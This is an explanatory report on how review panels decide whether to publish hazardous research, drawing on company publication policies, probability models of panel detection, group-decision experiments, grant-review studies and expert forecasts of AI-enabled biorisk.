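ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind blocked other papers altogether, including some that compared its Gemini models unfavourably with competitors' and some that it worried would look hostile because they revealed flaws in other companies' systems. A panel concerned about misuse might also delay a paper on a competitor's security flaws, so the decision alone doesn't reveal the motive. Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that one researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models.

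DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the company defended the changes as a balance between advancing research and protecting its competitive interests. These accounts all rely on the Financial Times, so they don't independently confirm one another, but the company's reply supports their main point.

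In a similar complaint, four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures. OpenAI said it had only expanded the scope of its economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

There is less evidence about journals and conferences. Editors have a reason to publish a striking result because it brings their journal attention. But some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics review also protects a conference's reputation and, in extreme cases, protects its organisers from legal liability.

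### What authors stand to lose

Authors usually lose the most from a refusal, so they have a reason to play down hazards, even to themselves. An unnamed DeepMind witness called being unable to publish "a career killer for a researcher". Keim objected that the March 2012 US policy didn't require anyone disinterested to review the authors' judgement.

A conference's threat to reject a paper can be effective even if another conference would accept it. Two of the interviewees were largely unworried about rejected papers being published elsewhere, because papers in lesser venues have little impact and count for little in academic careers. That may be true for researchers seeking promotion, but attackers can still read papers published in lesser venues.

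Strict rules can also lead authors to pass the check with as little thought as possible, as the copied and machine-written ethics sections at USENIX Security suggest. One senior interviewee compared this to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords. A short checklist might waste less time, but authors could fill it in carelessly too.

### Possible remedies

Organisations have tried several ways of making reviewers more independent, but few have measured the results.

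| Remedy | Where it has been tried | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Outside members | Google's 2019 council; philosophers at USENIX Security; evaluators inside AI companies | The council collapsed; the philosophers reportedly worked well; evaluators and companies have argued over publication |
| Published reasons | Ethics statements on a few conference papers | Mixed opinions, and preprints often omit the statement |
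| Fixed terms or rotation | OpenAI's one-year terms; DeepMind's rotating experts | Effect on decisions unknown |
| Separating funder and reviewer | Proposed in two US bills in 2025 | Untested at the federal level |
| Right of appeal | The US government's board on software flaws | Individual decisions are secret |
| Money held until review is complete | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review; federal review of risky biology proposals | Researchers must take part to receive the grant; the federal body is too new to judge |

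Outside members are more independent if they don't need the host's money and can publish without its approval. Fixed terms protect this independence less if members want the host to reappoint them, so a single long term would be safer than a series of short ones.

If a panel published its reasons, readers could more easily tell a safety decision from a commercial one. In interviews by Hantke and colleagues, junior researchers rated written summaries of ethics discussions at 4.10 out of 5, and senior researchers rated them at 3.70. Supporters said authors can't learn from a discussion they never see. Sceptics worried about extra work and about putting sensitive details in writing, such as a minor breach of the law. Hantke and colleagues suggest publishing anonymised rejection decisions, which would avoid some of these problems. A panel would still have to leave out details that could help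 an attacker.

Appeals can bias decisions toward release. Authors will appeal when a panel holds back their work, but the people a paper might endanger usually don't know that a panel has approved it. If only authors can appeal, the process will reverse some wrongful refusals but almost no wrongful approvals. The government's board on software flaws partly avoids this problem because any agency with a stake can contest a vote in either direction.

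A panel that can withhold grants has power over researchers who need them, but not over a company that funds its own research. To give a panel that power, the company would have to give up some control over release, for instance by letting a board committee with no stake in sales delay it. OpenAI's board committee can already delay a release, but its directors depend on staff to tell them when something is wrong.

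## Theory: when a mixed panel should find more

Even a panel whose members have nothing to gain or lose can let a hazard through. Somebody has to refer the work, at least one member has to notice the hazard, and the rest of the panel has to take that member seriously. The chance that a hazard changes the decision is therefore:

*chance of referral × chance that someone notices × chance that the panel heeds them*

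Mixing disciplines mostly affects the middle term. The probabilities in the examples below are invented to show how the three steps interact, although the records of working panels include a few real referral rates.

### Who notices the hazard

Suppose three security researchers review the smart lock paper from the earlier example. One danger is that a violent man could use the method to get into his former partner's flat. This is outside the researchers' field, and each has only a 20% chance of thinking of it. If their misses are independent, all three miss it 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so the panel catches it 49% of the time.

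But their misses probably aren't independent, because they had similar training and read the same papers. If they all miss the same things, the second and third reviewers add nothing and the panel catches the hazard only 20% of the time. A real panel of three researchers would probably fall between the two figures.

Now suppose someone who works at a women's refuge, and has a 60% chance of noticing the danger, replaces one researcher. If misses are independent, the panel has a 74% chance of catching it. Even if the two remaining researchers think exactly alike, the chance is 68%.

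Most of this gain comes from the refuge worker's relevant knowledge, not from just thinking differently. A philosopher with a 0.2 chance of noticing the problem would leave the panel's chance at 49% if everyone's misses were independent. If the researchers shared the same blind spots, the philosopher would raise the panel's chance only from 20% to 36%.

The swap can make the panel less likely to catch problems that a security researcher would spot. Suppose the attack also works on another company's lock. If each researcher has a 70% chance of noticing this and the refuge worker has a 10% chance, the swap lowers the panel's chance of catching it from 97% to 92%. The drop is small because the two remaining researchers rarely both miss it. If the researchers all miss the same things, the swap instead raises the panel's chance slightly, from 70% to 73%.

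If reviewers miss hazards independently and all hazards are equally serious, the swap improves the review when more than about one hazard in six is outside the field. Adding the refuge worker as a fourth member would avoid the loss but take more of people's time.

### Why referral and heeding can matter more

Suppose authors and editors refer 30% of papers that contain the hazard, and the panel heeds a member who notices it half the time. If three security researchers each miss the hazard independently of the others, their panel would change the decision on 7% of these papers (0.3 × 0.49 × 0.5). The panel with the refuge worker would do so on 11%.

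Even a panel that noticed everything could not do better than 15% with these referral and heeding rates. The original three researchers would reach 14.6% if either twice as many hazardous papers reached them or the panel always heeded whoever noticed the hazard. An organisation with little money might therefore do better to improve its referral form than to recruit an outsider.

The three steps also affect one another. Because authors often don't refer papers whose hazards lie outside their field, the refuge worker might do more good by helping to write the referral questions or reading a sample of papers that nobody referred.

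Whether a panel heeds a warning may also depend on who notices the problem. Suppose the panel heeds a warning half the time when at least one researcher shares it, but only a fifth of the time when it comes from the refuge worker alone. The mixed panel then changes the decision in 7.7% of cases, barely more than the 7.3% for three researchers. Hidden-profile experiments give each group member facts the others lack and test whether the group neglects them.

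### False alarms and voting rules

So far, a panel has raised a hazard whenever at least one reviewer noticed it. This rule helps a panel catch hazards but also produces many false alarms. Suppose three reviewers read 1,000 papers, 5 of them hazardous, and each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, the panel raises about 142 false alarms. If all five hazards are outside the field, the panel with the refuge worker catches about four of them, so only about 1 in 39 flagged papers is hazardous.

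If the refuge worker wrongly flags 15% of harmless papers instead of 5%, the panel's total rises to about 232 false alarms. Shared training would limit the number, because reviewers who always make the same mistakes would together raise only about 50.

Requiring two of the three members to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms, but at a high price. These figures assume independent judgements and a 5% false-alarm rate for everyone:

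| Panel and rule | Hazards outside the field caught | Hazards inside the field caught | False alarms per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three researchers, one flag is enough | 49% | 97% | 142 |
| Two researchers and the outsider, one flag is enough | 74% | 92% | 142 |
| Three researchers, majority needed | 10% | 78% | 7 |
| Two researchers and the outsider, majority needed | 23% | 53% | 7 |

Majority voting wastes much of the outsider's knowledge, because at least one researcher must also notice any hazard the outsider sees. The swap also reduces detection of hazards inside the field by more under this rule, because both remaining researchers usually have to notice them. The outsider is worth including only if at least about two-thirds of hazards are outside the field.

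People who favour majority votes often cite Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer. When voters are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. Three researchers who each have a 20% chance of noticing the danger to the former partner catch it 10% of the time by majority vote, but nine such researchers catch it only 2% of the time.

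A compromise is to let one member trigger a closer look but not block the paper. Suppose the second check clears 90% of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses 10% of the real hazards. The mixed panel then has about 14 false alarms and still catches 67% of the hazards outside the field. That is far more than a majority vote would catch, provided the people doing the second check understand the objection.

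### Averaging different estimates

Panels also estimate quantities, such as how long it would take a stranger to repeat a method. The *diversity prediction theorem*, which Lu Hong and Scott Page present in their work on group problem-solving, applies when a group averages its members' estimates:

*squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates*

Suppose the true answer is 12 months and three members guess 4, 10 and 16. Their average is 10, which is 2 months too low, so its squared error is 4. The members' squared errors are 64, 4 and 16, which average 28. The variance of the guesses around their average is 24, which equals the difference between 28 and 4.

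The group's squared error can never exceed the members' average squared error. But adding disagreement doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Romaniega (2023) points out in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* that changing the guesses changes both the members' average squared error and the variance. If the third member guesses 34 instead of 16, the variance rises from 24 to 168, but the group's average guess becomes 16 and its squared error rises from 4 to 16.

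Averaging can also pull the group away from a member who knows the answer. If the truth were 16 months, the third member's original guess would be exactly right and the group would be off by 6 months. The theorem guarantees only that a group does better than its typical member, which is of little use when the panel recruited one member for knowledge that the others lack.

### Does diversity beat ability?

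Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the best individuals. They summed this up as "diversity trumps ability".

Their evidence came from a computer simulation of 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with a random value up to 100. Each simulated problem solver had three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value and stopped when none of its steps led to one. In a group, the next solver started where the last one stopped, and the search ended when no solver could improve on the result.

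With step sizes up to 12, groups of the ten best solvers averaged 92.6 over 50 trials, and groups of ten random solvers averaged 94.5. With step sizes up to 20, the best-solver groups averaged 93.5 and the random groups 96.1. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places, much like reviewers who miss the same hazards.

But the solvers differed little in ability. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. A refuge worker and a security researcher would differ much more in their ability to check an attack on a lock. Hong and Page also acknowledged that they had left out communication and learning, and that people with different perspectives may have trouble understanding one another's solutions.

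They added a theorem to explain the result. It assumes that there is a single best solver, that no solver can always find the best answer, that no solver ever makes an answer worse, and that at least one solver can improve any answer that isn't already the best. Under these conditions, a large enough group drawn at random from a big enough pool will beat an equally large group of the pool's best solvers.

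Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, criticized both the theorem and the simulation. Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, showed that the theorem is false as stated because it needs the condition that no two answers have the same value. Thompson argued that the corrected theorem is trivial because it does little more than restate its assumptions.

Thompson explained why with dice. Suppose each face of a die stands for a different solver, and all six together can always find the best answer. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six. If we instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty solvers, they will all be copies of the single best one, and fifty copies do no better than one. The mixed group wins, but the example depends on a pool with many identical copies of each solver, and organisations don't hire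 from such pools.

Thompson also objected that randomness, rather than diversity, explained the simulation's result. In a rerun, groups with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

The replies mostly defend the simulation. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, but finds the discussion of randomness valuable. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argues that the dispute depends on how one measures diversity. The original diversity score compares step sizes position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they contain the same steps.

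In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulation with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They also built groups whose members together covered as many step sizes as possible, and these beat the random groups. This is good evidence against Thompson's explanation, because those groups were not chosen at random.

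However, Grim and colleagues found that the best solvers in the original simulation were not experts in the usual sense, because the values were random and doing well on one circle of points didn't predict doing well on another. When they made neighbouring points more alike, skill carried over from one problem to the next, and groups of the best solvers did slightly better than random groups. Random groups did better again when the solvers had a wider range of step sizes to draw on. Groups that combined top solvers with random ones often did better than groups of only one kind.

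Random groups also did relatively better when all members searched from the same point at once and the group adopted the best result than when members took turns. A review panel could do something similar by asking each member to list hazards before anyone speaks, though the simulation doesn't show that this would work with people.

Romaniega agreed with Thompson and proved an opposite theorem, that ability beats diversity. This theorem allows for disagreement and assumes that one member of the diverse group sometimes makes an answer worse. The two theorems reach opposite conclusions largely because their assumptions differ, so an organisation can't use either to decide whom to put on a panel.

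The Hong and Page simulation only partly fits release decisions. Listing ways to misuse or redact a paper is a kind of search, and a group of people with different knowledge may well find more of them. But the simulated solvers always agree on whether a new answer is better, while panel members can disagree about whether a hazard is real and must still decide whether to publish. The simulation therefore supports mixed panels more for finding hazards than for voting on them.

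### When several groups could publish

Suppose four laboratories independently make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each has its own review panel, and every panel wants to serve the public. If three panels hold the work back and the fourth approves it, the discovery still becomes public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The least cautious panel decides for everyone, and the more panels there are, the more likely it is that one of them is too optimistic about publishing.

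If each of *N* independent groups has a probability *p* of wrongly approving publication, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Bostrom and colleagues work through a case in which the true value of acting is −1 and each group's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single group would wrongly approve about 16% of the time, and with four groups the chance of publication is about 50%.

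A better panel at one laboratory does little to change this. If a mixed panel there halves its error rate to 8%, the overall chance of publication falls only from 50% to 45%. If all four laboratories make the same improvement, it falls to 28%.

Correlated mistakes across panels make wrongful publication less likely, although within a panel they make it more likely. If all four panels always make the same mistakes, the chance of wrongful publication is 16% rather than 50%. If laboratories recruit different kinds of outsider from one another, they could therefore make it more likely that one of them publishes, unless they also talk to one another.

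Something like this happened with the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* thought this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publishing it was a mistake.

They suggest several remedies. The groups could share their reasoning, but this may spread the dangerous information, and they may not know who else has made the discovery. Each group could also raise its threshold for publication, because it may be the most optimistic. In their example, where good and bad outcomes are equally likely beforehand, each of two groups should act only if it estimates the value at 0.54 or more. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.

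The groups could instead let one person or institution decide for all of them. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, though it would not correct that person's own mistakes. A shared panel with relevant expertise would be a more sensible choice. The proposed single ethics committee for the four main security conferences would play this role for papers submitted to them.

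The same problem can occur in reverse when any one member can block a release. If publication would do good by the same margin and each of four panel members wrongly objects 16% of the time, the panel will hold the paper back about half the time. This is another reason to let a single objection trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the curse does more good than harm. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, having several independent groups helps when publication would be beneficial, because one of them will probably publish even if the others are too cautious. A rule requiring everyone to agree could let one timid or self-interested laboratory suppress useful work. Whether the curse does more harm than good depends on how often the disputed work is really harmful, which the example does not show.

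Commercial competition can also make one laboratory's restraint less effective. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models how fast AI companies choose to do research, not whether they publish it. In the model, when one company slows down drastically, its rivals slow only a little, and the reduction in risk is 27% of what it would be under a common rule binding all the companies.

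A panel may still have good reason to withhold work that another laboratory could repeat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argue that people judging publication should consider all potential attackers, not only the most capable. A hostile government might make an AI discovery without help, but few attackers outside the research community may be able to. Many people who couldn't make the discovery themselves could use a paper that explains it.

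## Experiments on mixed groups and expert reviewers

No published experiment seems to have given the same hazardous research to a single-field panel and a mixed panel and compared the hazards each caught, and none appears to have tried this with AI systems as the reviewers. The experimental evidence is therefore indirect, and comes mostly from studies of students choosing between invented candidates, scientists scoring grant applications and conference papers, and specialists forecasting epidemics. These studies can still help show whether a panel member would notice a hazard, mention it and persuade the others.

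### Experienced reviewers and the same four projects

The closest thing to a direct test used individual reviewers, not panels. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* describes how 18 experienced dual-use reviewers and 49 students assessed projects from iGEM, a yearly competition in which student teams engineer organisms. One team used insects to carry a protective virus to crops, another extended the genetic code, a third helped a fungus get past a cockroach's immune system, and a fourth engineered bacteria to make the hallucinogen psilocybin. Between 8 and 11 of the experienced reviewers rated each project.

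The experienced reviewers disagreed widely. On two projects, their ratings covered four of the five points on the risk scale. The study found no sign that their risk ratings varied less than the students' did. On average, two experienced reviewers of the same project agreed on only five of eight possible measures, such as extra training or stopping the work. Their estimates of the share of synthetic biology research with dual-use potential ranged from 3% to 100%.

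The fungus project got the lowest average risk rating of the four, and the experienced reviewers gave it only 1.6 out of 5. Yet iGEM regards the project as a near miss and added rules on gain-of-function work afterwards. This shows that informed people can see the same work very differently, but it doesn't prove the reviewers wrong, since nobody knows the project's true risk.

Two of the eight experienced reviewers who answered would at least have seriously considered stopping the insect project, and one of eight would have done the same for the psilocybin project. If those shares held among reviewers generally, a random panel of five would include no one with that view 24% of the time for the insects (0.75⁵) and 51% of the time for psilocybin. A panel's decision to let a project continue could therefore depend on which reviewers were available.

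Real panels may disagree less than these reviewers did. The organisers chose projects that had already raised concern, so none was obviously safe or dangerous, and the reviewers couldn't question the teams or talk to one another. The study also didn't compare reviewers from different disciplines, so it can't show whether a mixed panel would have done better.

### Facts that only one member knows

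A mixed panel is useful only if its members tell one another what they know. Psychologists test whether groups share information with hidden-profile experiments, which split the relevant facts among a group's members. In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president, one of whom was the best on the full set of facts.

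When every student read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In the other groups, each student read only some of the facts in that candidate's favour, so the best candidate looked worse than a rival. The four students in each group still had all the facts between them, but only 18% of these groups chose the best candidate.

Later experiments produced similar results. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies of 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. They also mentioned about two standard deviations more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one person knew. Groups that brought up more of their unshared facts made better decisions.

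Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose each of four members mentions any given fact they know 30% of the time. A fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. Forgetting also favors shared facts, because the group loses a shared fact only if everyone forgets it.

Social habits make the problem worse. A fact that other members already know sounds more reliable than a new one, because they can confirm it. People also tend to form a preference before the meeting and then discount whatever contradicts it.

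Groups can choose badly even when they are paid for the right answer. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes rated each candidate's characteristics so that participants would agree on what counted as good, and offered them money for choosing the best candidate. The groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

In the smart lock example, the security researchers might all know that the manufacturer has a fix ready, while only the refuge worker knows how violent men get hold of such tools. The panel could easily spend most of its meeting on the fix. But it has some advantages over the students, because it invited the refuge worker for this knowledge, and that one fact might be enough to change the decision, whereas the students had to combine several.

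But the students' task had a right answer that they could work out from the facts, whereas a panel's task usually doesn't. Groups generally share more information when they can demonstrate that an answer is right, when the discussion has some structure and when members cooperate. They share less when their members differ more. The differences that make a cross-domain panel worth having may therefore also make its members less likely to share what they know.

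Groups make better decisions when their members disagree at the start. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had 135 groups of three people choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that began with different preferences did better, even when nobody had initially preferred the right candidate, and better still when one member had.

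*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012), a later review of this research, concluded that a group has to discuss and think about the information intensively and with little bias. Adding an outsider to a panel that still spends ten minutes on each paper does little to meet either requirement.

It also helps if members know who knows what. In *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (1995), Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum found that groups trying to solve a fictional murder discussed more of the clues that not everyone had when the experimenters told them which member had extra clues about which suspect. A chair could do the same by introducing the refuge worker as the person to ask about stalking, not just as an outside member.

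*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* recommends that members think privately and share their initial views before discussion starts. This would make it harder for a confident or senior member to steer the panel early on.

### How distance from a field changes a score

Experiments on grant reviewers give some idea of what a panel loses when it replaces an insider. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues worked with a US medical school that was offering grants for research on diseases of the hormone system. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, only some of whom had published on these diseases. Each scored 15 proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them.

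On a ten-point scale, researchers from outside the disease area gave scores that were 0.37 points higher on average. Boudreau and colleagues also measured each evaluator's distance from a proposal more finely, by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The most distant evaluators gave scores about a point higher than the closest ones. If the school had used only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal would have moved about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

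Evaluators' scores rose steadily with their distance from a proposal's subject, most likely because people close to a subject see more of a proposal's flaws. Boudreau and colleagues considered whether evaluators were marking down their rivals instead. If so, the effect should have been especially strong among the closest evaluators, but it wasn't. The effect also didn't depend on the evaluator's seniority.

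This supports the worry that a panel loses some knowledge when an outsider replaces an insider, but applying it to hazards is an extrapolation. The evaluators judged how much a proposal might help patients, not how somebody might misuse it. Even the "outsiders" were accomplished medical researchers at the same university, so they had much more in common with the applicants than a police detective would.

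In a panel of five, replacing the closest possible evaluator with the most distant would raise the average score by only about 0.2 points. Even after allowing for differences in proposal quality and evaluator harshness, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. A small panel's score therefore depends more on which people it includes than on how far they are from the field.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed about as often as pairs with less on whether an application deserved funding. Both kinds of pair agreed 81–82% of the time on the weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the time on the best ones. If release panels behave similarly, they may find it hardest to agree on excellent papers that also carry some risk.

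### Two panels, two answers

Discussion can make a panel look more certain than it should be. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers and divided them into four panels, which scored applications from the same pool of 25 for cancer research. Slides by Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give the level of agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

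| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers before discussion | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels after discussion | −0.05 |

Members of each panel largely came to agree, but agreement between panels was no better than chance. Pier and colleagues had expected discussion to bring the panels closer together. They link the result partly to conversations about what the scores meant. NIH uses a nine-point scale with labels such as "exceptional" and "outstanding", and each panel could settle on its own idea of how these labels differ.

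The procedure also gave most of the influence to the three members who read each application closely and announced their final scores aloud. The other members were expected to stay within the range of those scores or tell the panel that they had gone outside it, so a panel of 12 could mostly reflect the views of three. On a release panel that worked this way, an outsider who wasn't one of the three might have little effect.

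Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) concluded in a second paper from the project, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. The applications didn't differ much, however, since NIH had funded all 25 of them, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision. Reviewers would presumably agree more if they were comparing very different work, such as a method for making a virus more contagious and a study of plant growth.

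NeurIPS, the AI conference, has twice tested how consistent its review decisions are. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two separate committees review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of those papers.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 23% of them. Committees accepting papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. In 24 cases, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so even a unanimous decision may not predict what another panel would decide.

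The committees agreed even less about ethics. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If every flag was justified, the first committee missed 19 papers and the second missed 20. Some flags were probably false alarms, since reviewers were unsure what to flag. Still, a conference with only one committee would have sent very different papers to its ethics reviewers depending on which committee it had.

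This suggests an easy improvement to the referral step. Two people could read each paper separately, and any paper that either one flags could get a closer look. In the 2021 experiment, a second reading also turned up more ordinary mistakes. NeurIPS rejected four papers for what it considered a fatal flaw, although one committee had wanted to accept them.

Permanent panels might be more consistent. *Why do reviewers disagree?* cites an analysis of more than 50,000 European Union grant applications in which reviewers who had worked on earlier rounds of the same scheme disagreed less. But agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right, and people who work together for years may come to share blind spots.

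If two panels of cancer researchers can disagree this much, comparing one cross-domain panel with one panel of virologists would show very little. A researcher would need many panels of each kind to separate the effect of mixing disciplines from chance. That would be expensive, which may be one reason nobody seems to have done it.

### How well experts foresee harm

A release panel has to predict how people will use a result. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, has tested specialists on similar questions. It often compares them with *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments who usually aren't specialists in the subject.

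*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters of how language models might change the risk of an epidemic. Of the experts, 59% said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% knew only biosecurity and 17% knew only laboratory biology.

The median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. That rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect a model to do this until after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it had reached that level by April 2025.

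A panel that relied on these experts could therefore have treated a present danger as a distant one. The experts' conditional answers were still useful, because anyone who had written down "1.5% if a model passes this test" knew how to revise the estimate when a model passed. Release panels could likewise record which events would change their decision.

In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against tricks for getting round safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. Those measures require knowledge of AI, biology and regulation, which is a reasonable argument for having all three on a panel. The study didn't test whether such a panel would make better forecasts.

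In a follow-up, experts made the opposite mistake. The nonprofit Active Site had run a trial in which 153 beginners spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many beginners would complete all three core tasks.

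| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. All the groups were small, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the virologists were probably the least accurate. They knew the laboratory best, yet they seem to have thought the work was easier than it is, perhaps because they had forgotten what it is like to be a beginner. This is surprising because one objection to putting outsiders on a panel is that they will make this mistake. The trial is a poor guide to what beginners could do with the much stronger models available now.

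The Forecasting Research Institute has also compared forecasts with outcomes in a broader tournament, which began in 2022 with 169 specialists and superforecasters. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers when the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. On four measures of AI progress, however, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters 10%.

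The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This is good evidence for collecting several separate estimates, as the theorem on averaging would suggest, but it doesn't show that the people need to come from different fields. Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost unrelated to what people believed about long-term dangers, so an organisation can't assume that the best short-term forecasters are also reliable about harms decades away.

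### Whether discussion brings people closer

In that tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months to persuade one another, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. The specialists remained more pessimistic, especially about AI.

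The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that might settle the dispute. The median estimate of the probability fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public, which had little to do with the debate.

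Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, while the worried group thought of what had happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A mixed panel could have a similar disagreement about a dangerous paper, and another meeting might not resolve it.

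The follow-up with virologists was more encouraging. Three months after their first forecasts, 65 of the 77 participants learned how the beginners had done and saw one another's predictions. Their estimates of the risk of a major outbreak then spanned a notably narrower range. Parry and colleagues can't say how much of this came from the trial's results and how much from seeing other people's forecasts, since participants received both. But a measured result probably gave them something to agree on that arguments alone would not have. A divided panel might therefore do better to commission a quick test, such as asking a competent stranger to follow the method, than to keep debating.

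### Tools that prompt people to think of harms

A questionnaire or a language model is cheaper than a panel, but may not change anyone's mind. The students who assessed the iGEM projects rated each one before and after answering detailed questions adapted from US government guidance on harms and benefits. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* found no significant change in their ratings. The questions might still have helped the students think of new harms, but the ratings would not show this if their overall view stayed the same.

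Tools that suggest specific harms look more promising. *AHA!* (Buçinca et al., 2023) describes one for AI products. The tool produces short scenarios by combining ways an AI system might go wrong with the people it might affect, and crowd workers and a language model then describe the harm that could follow. Across five possible AI products, the tool collected 4,113 harms. The people and the model together produced a more varied set than either did alone.

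Buçinca and colleagues also interviewed nine responsible AI professionals, who said the tool had shown them harms and potentially affected groups that they didn't think they would have come up with themselves. This is the most direct evidence that such a tool can help identify hazards people miss, but it relies on nine people's guesses about what they would otherwise have thought of.

*Farsight* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, describes a tool that shows developers possible harms while they write instructions for a language model. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using the tool. This suggests that people can learn from its suggestions, at least for a short time.

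Both tools deal with AI products, where many harms are familiar and easy to describe. A language model would need more specialised knowledge to identify how someone could misuse a virology paper, though the troubleshooting test suggests that models have had some since 2025. Asking a model about such a paper could also reveal sensitive details to the company that runs the model.

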